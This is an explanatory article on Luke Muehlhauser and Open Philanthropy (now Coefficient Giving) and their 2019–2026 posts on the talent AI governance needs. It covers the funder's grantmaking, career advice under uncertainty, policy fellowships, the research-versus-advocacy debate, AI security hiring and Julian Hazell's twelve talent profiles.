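# Luke Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy on the people AI governance needs

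## The author, the funder and the posts

Luke Muehlhauser leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. From 2019 to 2026, Muehlhauser and his colleagues published posts about the people this field needed more of. They asked first for information security specialists, later for future policy officials, lawyers and hardware engineers, and most recently for grantmakers. They made all of these requests because they were worried about global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of worldwide harm, here mainly from AI or engineered pathogens.

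Before joining Open Philanthropy in 2015, Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, one of the first organisations to study the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Luke Muehlhauser*, he began as a research analyst and worked on subjects including animal consciousness and forecasting before he took over the AI governance grants. Natália, Crowley and David_Kristoffersson, in the wiki entry *Luke Muehlhauser*, place the analyst job at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The two accounts are consistent, because Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and a foundation called Good Ventures and became independent only in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

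### How the money moves

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The couple has given more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The foundation has no staff. The Coefficient Giving employees who find, investigate and recommend grants for it are usually called grantmakers.

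The grantmaker investigates a potential grant and obtains conditional approval within the organisation, and an internal team collects the details needed for payment. Coefficient Giving then sends a formal recommendation to a body that can pay, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a sponsor of donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors direct gifts to charities), or Coefficient Giving's own public charity. The paying body carries out the legal checks. The largest donors are closely connected to this process. Coefficient Giving discloses that Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers and that Moskovitz sits on it.

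For most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Its leaders chose the new name partly to show that other donors were welcome. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it directed over $100 million from such donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to mid-November. By comparison, it reports having helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion since the start.

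The difference between recommending a grant and paying for it used to matter little, because Good Ventures accepted nearly every recommendation Open Philanthropy made. By late 2024, Good Ventures had begun to avoid some areas. In November of that year, Muehlhauser, who posts on forums as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that the team working on catastrophic risks regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists, who turned down most of its suggestions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that people should stop writing "OP is funding X". Muehlhauser agreed and said his team was changing its own usage.

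People listen to this funder mainly because of its size. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026 lists $409 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, followed by $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. The figures are rough, and some money appears in more than one row, but Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the table's total for that year. The fortune behind it also supports another large source of AI safety grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that fund recommended in its main round of 2026.

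A job seeker can therefore read a list of missing people as a forecast of which jobs somebody will pay for, and the head of an organisation can read it as a hint about whom to hire. The funder also paid individuals directly to study or change careers, under a programme that moved in September 2026 to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work. A commenter named Jason told Muehlhauser in 2024 that anyone thinking of moving into the field needs to know whether "the 800-pound gorilla funder" will be closed to them. Muehlhauser had already considered this dependence from the funder's side. In 2019 he and Zabel worried that if Open Philanthropy hired a security expert to help its grantees, the grantees might feel obliged to work with that person despite their misgivings. The funder's influence doesn't make its judgement about missing people any better than someone else's,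 but it does mean that a mistaken judgement would affect many careers and hiring decisions before anyone with comparable money corrected it.

### The grantmaking post of December 2020

In December 2020, Muehlhauser first explained the purpose of his grants to a general audience in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which opens with a story from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter, later the US defence secretary, and several co-authors wrote a report for it. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke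 of the report's "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

By the end of the year, Nunn and Lugar had introduced a bill that Carter helped to draft. The resulting programme gave former Soviet states scientific help and hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle their arsenals and guard what was left. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

According to an account by Carter and William Perry, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. The foundations' contribution was to fund a group of experts who had a finished analysis ready when two senators could use one. Muehlhauser offers the example only as evidence that governing a technology can sharply reduce a catastrophic risk, and adds that he does not mean to liken AI to the Soviet arsenal.

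The risks he had in mind come from transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system need not be generally intelligent to qualify. Muehlhauser's example, which he hopes is very unlikely, is a handful of narrow programs that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended war. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

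In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals to fund. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim, such as a policy, that would make good outcomes from transformative AI more likely if achieved. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring growth and calmer politics, but leave less time to make the systems safe. In cases like these he did not know whether success would do good or harm, which he calls "sign uncertainty".

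A footnote gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If half of the cases that achieved nothing did 100 units of harm instead, the expected benefit would fall to 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, or $100,000 a unit. The grant would still have a 40% chance of success, but it may well fall below the funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar that a funder will accept.

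So Muehlhauser looked for work to fund that seemed useful whichever policies turned out to be right. He funded research into how AI might develop and which goals deserved support, for instance at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He also backed the few goals he trusted, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in how advanced systems behave. The Wilson Center and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, received grants to train and advise governments. Other money paid for scholarships and advice on policy careers.

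That last category grew out of the uncertainty. In 2024 lukeprog was still unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them, and gave this as the reason most of the funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. This explains a good deal about the posts, because a funder that can't say which laws it wants can still ask for more capable people near the places where laws will be written. But this only postpones the problem, because those people will eventually push for something, quite possibly before anyone has settled which goals are good.

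### Who wrote what

Muehlhauser wrote or co-wrote five of the six posts that matter most here. Several of the six first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

- 20 June 2019: Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, ask for security specialists whose main concern is global catastrophic risk (the "GCR" of the title). Claire Zabel was a colleague at Open Philanthropy.
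- December 2020: Muehlhauser's grantmaking post asks for nobody in particular.
- 16 July 2021: lukeprog (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, addresses adherents of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He wants them to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise a person's later influence.
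- 19 December 2023: Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See*, gives twelve talent profiles, which are short descriptions of hypothetical people whom a funder would like to support or see hired.
- 14 November 2024: Muehlhauser's clarifications about funding mostly correct misunderstandings, but in replies five days later he asks for people to start right-of-centre policy groups.
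- 13 May 2026: lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, asks for grantmakers, in large part to do active grantmaking: identifying a missing project and recruiting someone to start it, as opposed to judging the applications that arrive.

Julian Hazell had already argued for more grantmakers in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. The newest request, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, has no individual author. It is a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, launched in September 2026.

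Hazell signed the 2023 list and writes as "I" throughout. It is the best known of these and the easiest to credit to the wrong person, because it appeared on the funder's own website and concerns the field in which Muehlhauser was the funder's most visible voice. Hazell based it partly on his own conversations with AI governance experts and presents its twelve profiles as a few examples among many. He had been a grantmaker on Muehlhauser's team for about four months. He joined in August 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*.

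The posts differ in how far they speak for the funder. Zabel and Muehlhauser state that their post does not represent an official position, and Muehlhauser says the same of his 2021 advice, adding that his colleagues may disagree with it. In the 2024 clarifications, he uses "we" when he describes the funder declining most funding opportunities and recommending policy work aimed at conservatives to several donors. He uses "I" when he says that the leading AI companies are creating enormous risks and need substantial regulation. In May 2026, when he is hiring, he uses "we" again.

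According to lukeprog, "no single institutional view exists" at Open Philanthropy on how large the danger is. Since 2010, his own reasoning has led him to believe that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power over events. He is more agnostic when he gives weight to what other informed people think.

The funder's official view is that the field lacks people. In 2025 Oehlsen and Berger, the funder's chief executive, wrote on its behalf that AI safety and security faced "a severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck". The posts' claims about which people the field lacks most have largely been the judgement of whoever signed them.

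### The division of work since July 2026

Muehlhauser no longer oversees all the work these posts discuss. On 9 July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would oversee the funder's work on US AI policy, its government relations and a fund for economic growth. Watney had co-founded and jointly run the Institute for Progress, a think tank the funder had supported from early on. Muehlhauser helped recruit Watney to take over the US AI policy work.

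An earlier version of Luke Muehlhauser's Coefficient Giving staff page called him managing director for AI Governance & Policy. He renamed the team AI Governance & International Policy to avoid confusion with Watney's team. The Coefficient Giving staff page for Ed Williams, one of the team's recent hires, still used the new name in September 2026, and no later change is known.

The handover is deliberately incomplete, so Muehlhauser's team may still make some grants on US policy, although Coefficient Giving hopes that Watney will eventually take responsibility for all of them. The fifth of Hazell's twelve profiles, a policy professional with years of experience in Washington, now falls mainly to Watney's team. That team was hiring its own grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs" when Coefficient Giving announced Watney's appointment.

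## The 2021 advice on careers under uncertainty

In July 2021, seven months after explaining his grants to a general audience, Muehlhauser wrote a forum post for readers who already shared his concern for the long-run future. Since about 2015, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted. Muehlhauser blamed three bottlenecks and advised these readers on what to do with their careers while the bottlenecks lasted. He called the advice "fairly tentative" and hoped that some people would think the matter through and do something quite different.

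### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. He combined an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists with a 2019 survey in which 40% of respondents put the long-term future first, which gives about 2,600 people. By comparison, the United States alone had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Even fewer longtermists had the skills and experience for AI governance, so most of his grants went to people who, as far as he knew, weren't longtermists and may never have heard of the idea.

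This would matter less if Muehlhauser had known what he wanted done, because someone with no interest in the far future can still draft a good regulation. But he didn't know which intermediate goals would help, a problem he had described in 2020 as "sign uncertainty". He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, but they couldn't agree on whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years earlier. He would have spent large sums without a consensus if he had been confident himself, but he took the disagreement as evidence that the questions were hard.

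The third bottleneck makes it hard to clarify the goals by paying for research. Muehlhauser found it difficult to define a project that would do this if someone without a longtermist outlook carried it out. In a minority of cases, this was because the research could spread dangerous information. More often, it was because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about. An economist asked whether faster AI progress is good might study wages over the next decade and never consider how long engineers need to make the systems safe.

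Each shortage makes the others worse. With so few sympathetic people, few researchers can work on the goals. While the goals stay unclear, the funder can't confidently pay the far larger number of capable people who don't share its outlook, so it keeps relying on the same few thousand. Some useful research was still done on conventional policy subjects. Muehlhauser's short list of the most informative research since 2015 included work on semiconductor supply chains by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

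One reader asked why longtermism was needed, since people who care mainly about the present also think that everyone dying would be very bad. Another answered that this argument works only if the danger is high, because with an extinction risk below 1% a century, humanity could expect to last more than 10,000 years and the risk would barely shorten the life of anyone now alive. Given how dangerous Muehlhauser thinks superintelligence would be, the first reader seems to have the stronger argument. Worry about AI has also spread widely since 2021. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Being worried doesn't qualify someone to draft rules, but a funder in 2026 could look for skilled people well beyond the few thousand of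 2021.

### Four pieces of advice

If nobody knows which policy will matter, people should base their career choices more on what will be useful whichever policy does. Muehlhauser's first recommendation is therefore to give extra weight to learning what you are good at, developing skills and building other career capital.

He then suggested aiming for influence later instead of now. A person could build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service in a government or company while continuing to think about the strategic questions. If people in the field worked out what they wanted done, this person would be in a position to help do it. They would also learn on the job what constrains decision-makers, which would help with the strategic questions.

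The third recommendation was to increase the number of thoughtful longtermists with relevant skills, which directly addresses the first bottleneck. Someone senior enough to hire people can do this as part of the job.

He was most cautious about strategy research. Several people had tried it, himself included, and he wasn't sure the field had learned much from their work. He advised most newcomers to first study many subjects, talk at length with the veterans, and work in a key government or a leading AI lab, ideally both. Or they could take a narrow question from someone who already had those advantages and answer it without knowing exactly why it mattered. This avoids part of the third bottleneck, because the person with those advantages frames the question.

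A reader who had helped governments make long-term decisions disagreed with the caution. He thought work on intermediate goals was highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He had seen almost none of the basic steps he would expect, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario planning or tabletop exercises. He asked people at several research organisations, who repeatedly told him that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. He had also found the work fairly easy himself. His own goal was for people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions when the time came. He derived specific policies from that goal, including clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

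Muehlhauser agreed that little such work was going on at any given time, but he said that people had done a fair amount of it over the years without publishing it, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. People disagreed even about whether to make governments generally smarter about AI policy. Some thought this would be harmful, and others thought it wouldn't be very important.

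The reader and Muehlhauser were partly judging goals by different standards. The reader could easily produce a goal that seemed good to him, whereas Muehlhauser wanted one that would survive argument with informed people who started from other premises. But the reader reasonably asked for more of the work to be public. Outsiders can't check or improve unpublished analysis, or tell whether it failed because the problem is hard or because the analysis was poor.

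### AI crunch time

Muehlhauser suggested preparing for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years, though he didn't argue for these numbers.

He expected many of the decisions to fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to technology companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few important semiconductor firms. His examples of the technology companies were Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Of the three top AI companies that Nolan and Forlini name in 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), only Google DeepMind was part of a company on his list. Someone who relied on his examples might therefore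 have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, although his general description would still have led them to the right kind of employer.

A reader who took the advice in 2021 and needed ten years to become influential would be ready in 2031. The table shows the cases in which crunch time would be over by then, and how much would remain if it were long.

| Crunch time starts | Too late if it lasts | Years remaining if it lasts 15 |
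|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 to 6 years | 9 |
| 2026 | 2 to 5 years | 10 |
| 2027 | 2 to 4 years | 11 |
| 2028 | 2 or 3 years | 12 |
| 2029 | 2 years | 13 |
| 2030 | never within his range | 14 |
| 2031 or later | never within his range | 15 |

Muehlhauser's ranges allow 36 starting years and 14 lengths for crunch time, or 504 combinations. The reader misses crunch time altogether in only 15 of them, a 3% risk if all are equally likely. He didn't say they were, but if his 2021 guesses were roughly right, a decade of preparation was a sensible bet.

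The bet looks much worse with shorter timelines, because it fails only when crunch time comes early and passes quickly. If crunch time started in 2026 and lasted four years, someone who took the advice in 2021 would be ready in 2031, a year after it ended. Someone who first took the advice in 2026 would be ready in 2036 and would need the same crunch time to last more than ten years. The advice to build skills still holds if the skills are useful within a year or two, but the advice to accumulate seniority mostly doesn't, except for people who already have some. In May 2026 Muehlhauser was hiring grantmakers for jobs that existed then, which is very different from asking people to prepare for a role in the 2030s.

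The example treats influence as arriving all at once in the tenth year. But a junior official may draft a clause that survives into the final text, and Muehlhauser noted that people might make many of the most important decisions before crunch time began. This is a reason to enter government early, even in a junior post.

### From the Technology Policy Fellowship to Horizon

Muehlhauser recommended a programme that his employer was starting to readers who might want a career in US policy. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the second round, for placements in 2023. Candidates for placements in think tanks and federal agencies trained part-time for ten weeks, and could keep working or studying during that time. They then had two months to find a host organisation. Staff coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but anyone who didn't find a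 host had to leave. Candidates for placements in Congress trained full-time in Washington. The standard stipend was $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for the rest, and a placement could last up to two years. Applicants didn't need any policy experience.

All 15 finalists in the first round found placements. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for this 2022 cohort, or about $191,000 a fellow. The total included running costs and grants to some of the hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar organisations, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment. Three went to federal departments or agencies, and two went to the Senate.

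Open Philanthropy has since closed the programme, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, now runs a very similar one. It trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and places them in the same three kinds of office. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Open Philanthropy was Horizon's initial funder. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11,837,990 in 2023, nearly 99% of the gifts listed for that year on Grantable's grants database page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

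The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advert from early 2026, *Senior Program Associate*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training 35 more. The 80 may include the 15 people in Open Philanthropy's own first cohort, which was also in 2022. By July, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) described a community of over 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon's review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gives a larger figure of over 150 people in three years, which covers all of Horizon's programmes.

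Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its case for donating, that every fellow who had finished went on to work in policy or public service. So the model does get people into Washington jobs, and they stay in the field. Without a comparison with the applicants Horizon turned down, it is harder to say whether the fellows would have got such jobs anyway.

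David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying for congressional AI fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask who was behind them. Open Philanthropy also had a possible financial interest, because it had been an early backer of OpenAI, which had a great deal at stake in AI law. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that it or its grantees had financial motives "misguided". He said it funded many people in AI policy who didn't particularly share its fears of catastrophe. He and Remco Zwetsloot, who leads Horizon, pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

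That last reply shows that outside funding of congressional staff is ordinary, but it doesn't answer the worry that a funder might choose people for their opinions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the staff of the original Technology Policy Fellowship said their programme differed from those two in that they were "particularly excited" about fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term implications. Their application form asked how a candidate's plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. Critics therefore had some grounds for raising the question, although this was the funder's own programme, not Horizon's, and the staff expressed a preference, not a requirement.

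The fellows matter more because Congress has so few specialists of its own. In October 2026, Irwin found that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI (*Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, 2026). In an office without such a staffer, a single well-informed fellow can be very useful to the member and, for the same reason, quite influential.

By then the politics had become more hostile. In mid-September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, has accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under secretaries called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini describe such attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. The officials were attacking the movement, not policy fellows, but a Republican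 office may still care if a fellow's stipend traces back to the movement's largest funder.

### Researchers and advocates

The 2021 advice prepares people to act once somebody knows what to do. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued in seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that the field had for some time known enough to act. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which pressed Congress to pass AI safety laws. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he described many good ideas as "orphaned", meaning that researchers had proposed them but nobody had turned them into bills or found them a champion. He had an obvious interest in the matter, since the major funders had turned CAIP down, and it ceased operations that summer.

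In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe (2025) responds directly to Muehlhauser's uncertainty. He notes that by 2023 Muehlhauser was sure enough to list policies he tentatively thought would help, and argues that even this much hesitation was out of date. He argues that one can support a basic safeguard without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. Under this safeguard, someone besides the chief executive, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, would check the decision before a company releases a billion-dollar model. The chief executive gets much of the profit from an early release and bears little of the harm if it goes wrong, so a second opinion should improve the decision on average.

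This is a good answer to the claim that nobody knows whether any policy would help, but a weaker one to a funder with a funding bar, because a policy can do some good and still be a poor use of the next million dollars. Muehlhauser had reported that objection in 2021, when he wrote that some people doubted whether a smarter government would be decisive.

Several readers worried about backlash. One argued that advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration simply because it was in power, and that when it adopted some of them, this was enough to turn Republicans against a fairly neutral subject. Green-Lowe replied that the mistake was to rely on an executive order, and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. He doubted that Republicans were deeply opposed. Events in 2026 partly support both views. The Trump administration was attacking the movement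 most associated with AI risk, but Nathaniel Moran, a Republican whom Trump had endorsed, introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities. He also co-sponsored a bill that would require them to keep the ability to shut their models down. Irwin adds that most Republican politicians are still reluctant to discuss the risks.

Green-Lowe also argued that the imbalance exists because researchers fund researchers. He went through the public profiles of staff at five large AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found one definite expert in political advocacy, five doubtful cases and ten people with roughly a year of incidental experience. He counted each doubtful case as half an advocacy expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5. For academic researchers, he counted 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds, plus a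 half for each doubtful case and for three of the ten, for a total of 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19. The ratio is 3.8, or "almost 4", academic researchers for every advocacy expert.

The exact figure is not very reliable, because it depends on how he counted five doubtful cases. The ratio would have been 2.2 if he had counted them all wholly as advocates and 8.6 if he had counted them all wholly as researchers. He also classed policy research at Washington think tanks as academic in style and put some recent graduates in the same group. Researchers outnumber advocates on any of these weightings, so he is probably right about who works at the funders. His claim that this is why they favour research is weaker. Muehlhauser, who leads one of the teams in question, had publicly given a different reason since 2020, which was that he doubted which measures would help.

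Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders. Some corrected his facts, but he wrote that none answered the main charge. The closest thing to an answer is Open Philanthropy's rejection letter to CAIP, which he published in full. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and said its likely effect fell short of an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations. These are American nonprofits that may lobby far more freely than charities can, but their donors get less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy also wrote that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them. Its stated objections were therefore to CAIP itself and to the cost of this kind of grant. Green-Lowe complained that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks, and he was right that without them an applicant can't tell a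 considered judgement from a prejudice.

Other readers defended the funders. One thought it healthy for a field to propose many more policies than it drafts, since some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. Another warned that funders often have private reasons for a refusal and little incentive to publish them, so a donor who steps in may fund a group that better-informed people had good reason to avoid.

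In a forum note that wasn't addressed to Green-Lowe, Muehlhauser wrote as lukeprog that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, and not from "splashy public communications". His examples include export controls on chips and the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act. This view counts against publicity campaigns more than against work like CAIP's, much of which was meetings with congressional staff. It also fits his 2021 advice to spend years earning credibility inside institutions.

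A later critic searched Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants and found that only three of 158 were for policy work. A reader named five more above $1 million, and the critic conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method. But the recipients of those grants all seemed to be charities too. The critic had found only one notable grant to a lobbying group, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. The funder has changed more in its staffing than in its grants. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy hired a policy specialist whom Green-Lowe accepted as a real expert. Watney, who took over the funder's US AI policy work in 2026, had run a Washington think tank, though Green-Lowe's census wouldn't automatically have counted that as advocacy experience.

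## The specialists asked for in 2019 and 2023

The advice to build credibility and wait left readers to choose their own field, but two other posts were more specific. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser asked people who already worried about global catastrophes to learn information security, which means stopping hackers and other intruders from reading or altering information. In a December 2023 list, Hazell mostly asked instead for people who already had a profession and might apply it to AI.

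### Why the funder wanted security experts

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other capable attackers to target the leading AI projects more and more. Malicious or careless thieves could become the first to deploy the world's most advanced AI. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, who would then rush to release systems without enough time to check that they were safe. Zabel and Muehlhauser add in a footnote that a developer with a comfortable lead will more readily use some of it for safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the system in the meantime.

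The same skills matter in biology. Someone who studies defences against a pathogen may write down a weakness to fix it, and the note would be just as useful to an attacker. The authors believed that some states were still running bioweapons programmes and that states were the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks. Such worries were already limiting what Open Philanthropy and its grantees could study.

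In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time expert to work out which protections were feasible, help grantees adopt them and build a field of specialists concerned with catastrophic risk. Sixteen months later it still hadn't found one. Senior security professionals consistently described a seller's market. A talented expert could run a large team at a technology company for a six- or seven-figure salary, and the job would impress future employers. Open Philanthropy's role matched no standard job title, and its staff knew too little about security to judge candidates well. They were also wary of hiring someone who would learn the weak points of every system they wanted to protect.

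One reader had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. He suspected the funder wanted something rarer, such as someone who could invent new cryptographic methods. One author replied that the typical role was closer to a security officer's. This person would work out who might attack, possibly a foreign state, then design partly custom defences and train staff to use them. The funder had tried a few consultants, but they hadn't met its needs.

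The authors therefore hoped that people who already cared about catastrophic risk would train in a strong industry team, perhaps at Google, or in an agency such as the NSA, and then move into work on reducing that risk. They suggested this only to people who could accept not finding a relevant job within a couple of years, though these people would at least have a well-paid profession.

### How the forecasts have held up

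Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on catastrophic risk could use about 3 to 15 security experts in 2019, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years. They called it "plausible" that demand would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

Ma (2026) comes closest to a count in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, which reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Together, the two companies made 55 of these hires in less than a year and 87 since the start of 2024, not counting any OpenAI made in 2024, for which there is no figure.

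These jobs differ slightly from those in the 2019 forecast. Counterintelligence staff look for spies and leakers, and a company would want them to protect its profits even if nobody there worried about catastrophe. But the figures also leave out many of the engineers who secure the servers, and by the 2019 argument, anyone who makes advanced AI harder to steal reduces the risk. If company security staff count, demand almost certainly passed 75 about three years early. The evidence is weaker for specialists outside the big AI companies. *AI security*, a 2026 profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions a dozen other places to do this work, including RAND, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. An average of just over two specialists at each would bring the total above 25.

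The companies also got around the hiring problem that had defeated Open Philanthropy, partly by offering between $200,000 and $500,000 for most of the counterintelligence jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security, hired in August 2025, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. This weakens part of the 2019 case, because a company can evidently build a security team without waiting for people who came to the subject through a concern about catastrophe.

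It hasn't made the models safe from states, though. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their practices, considers this well short of what they would need against China. She says better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, which could slow the companies' research. If she is right, the companies fall short partly because they are unwilling to accept delay, and hiring more specialists won't change that. A security chief who worries about catastrophe might argue harder for the delay, which is probably the best remaining reason to want people with that motive in the job.

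In the comments on the 2019 post, one of its authors recalled that some people had advised against a career in security because there might be too few important jobs. The author conceded that there would probably be fewer than in AI policy, but still expected a substantial number. The author also argued that few people focused on catastrophic risk and fewer still would suit security work, so even if many of the suitable ones trained for it, they might not meet the need. Hiring since 2024 supports the author's view.

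The other objection has held up better. A commenter who had once tried to hire a security officer suspected that people can be trained in machine learning more reliably than in security, so it might be worth persuading established security experts to care about catastrophic risk. He called these claims "bold" and "unsubstantiated", and added that many security people he knew thought the movement's worries were mistaken. But 80,000 Hours was giving much the same advice by 2026. It recommends the work mainly to people with security experience, because they can learn what they need to know about AI far faster than an AI specialist can learn security. It finds the worst shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and of people who combine deep security experience with an understanding of modern machine learning. Coefficient Giving itself was still looking for security expertise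 in 2026, this time for a grantmaking role.

### Hazell's twelve profiles

By 2023 the funder's staff were also asking for established experts. Hazell's list includes a security specialist who has already "played a pivotal role" in protecting a major technology company. The table groups all twelve profiles by the work they would support.

| Work | People Hazell wanted |
|---|---|
| Chips | An engineer at a leading chip designer, chip manufacturer, equipment maker or cloud provider who has become interested in hardware measures against AI risk |
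| Evaluations | A machine learning researcher who wants to move into technical governance work, such as testing models and assessing threats |
| Security | A specialist from a major technology company who wants to protect advanced AI from theft |
| Law | A legal scholar or practising lawyer with experience in technology, antitrust or liability law |
| Policy and treaties | A good manager with at least ten years' professional experience who wants to enter policy in the US, UK or EU; a Washington policy professional with a record of influential changes; a US national security expert who knows international agreements |
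| Standards | A technology policy expert who has helped set standards |
| Biology | A biologist who has researched or helped to write biosecurity policy |
| Economics | An economist of growth who wants to forecast the effects of AI |
| Journalism | A strong researcher and writer who wants to cover the risks and benefits of AI |
| Academic leadership | An experienced academic with an interdisciplinary background who could found an AI governance institute at a leading university |

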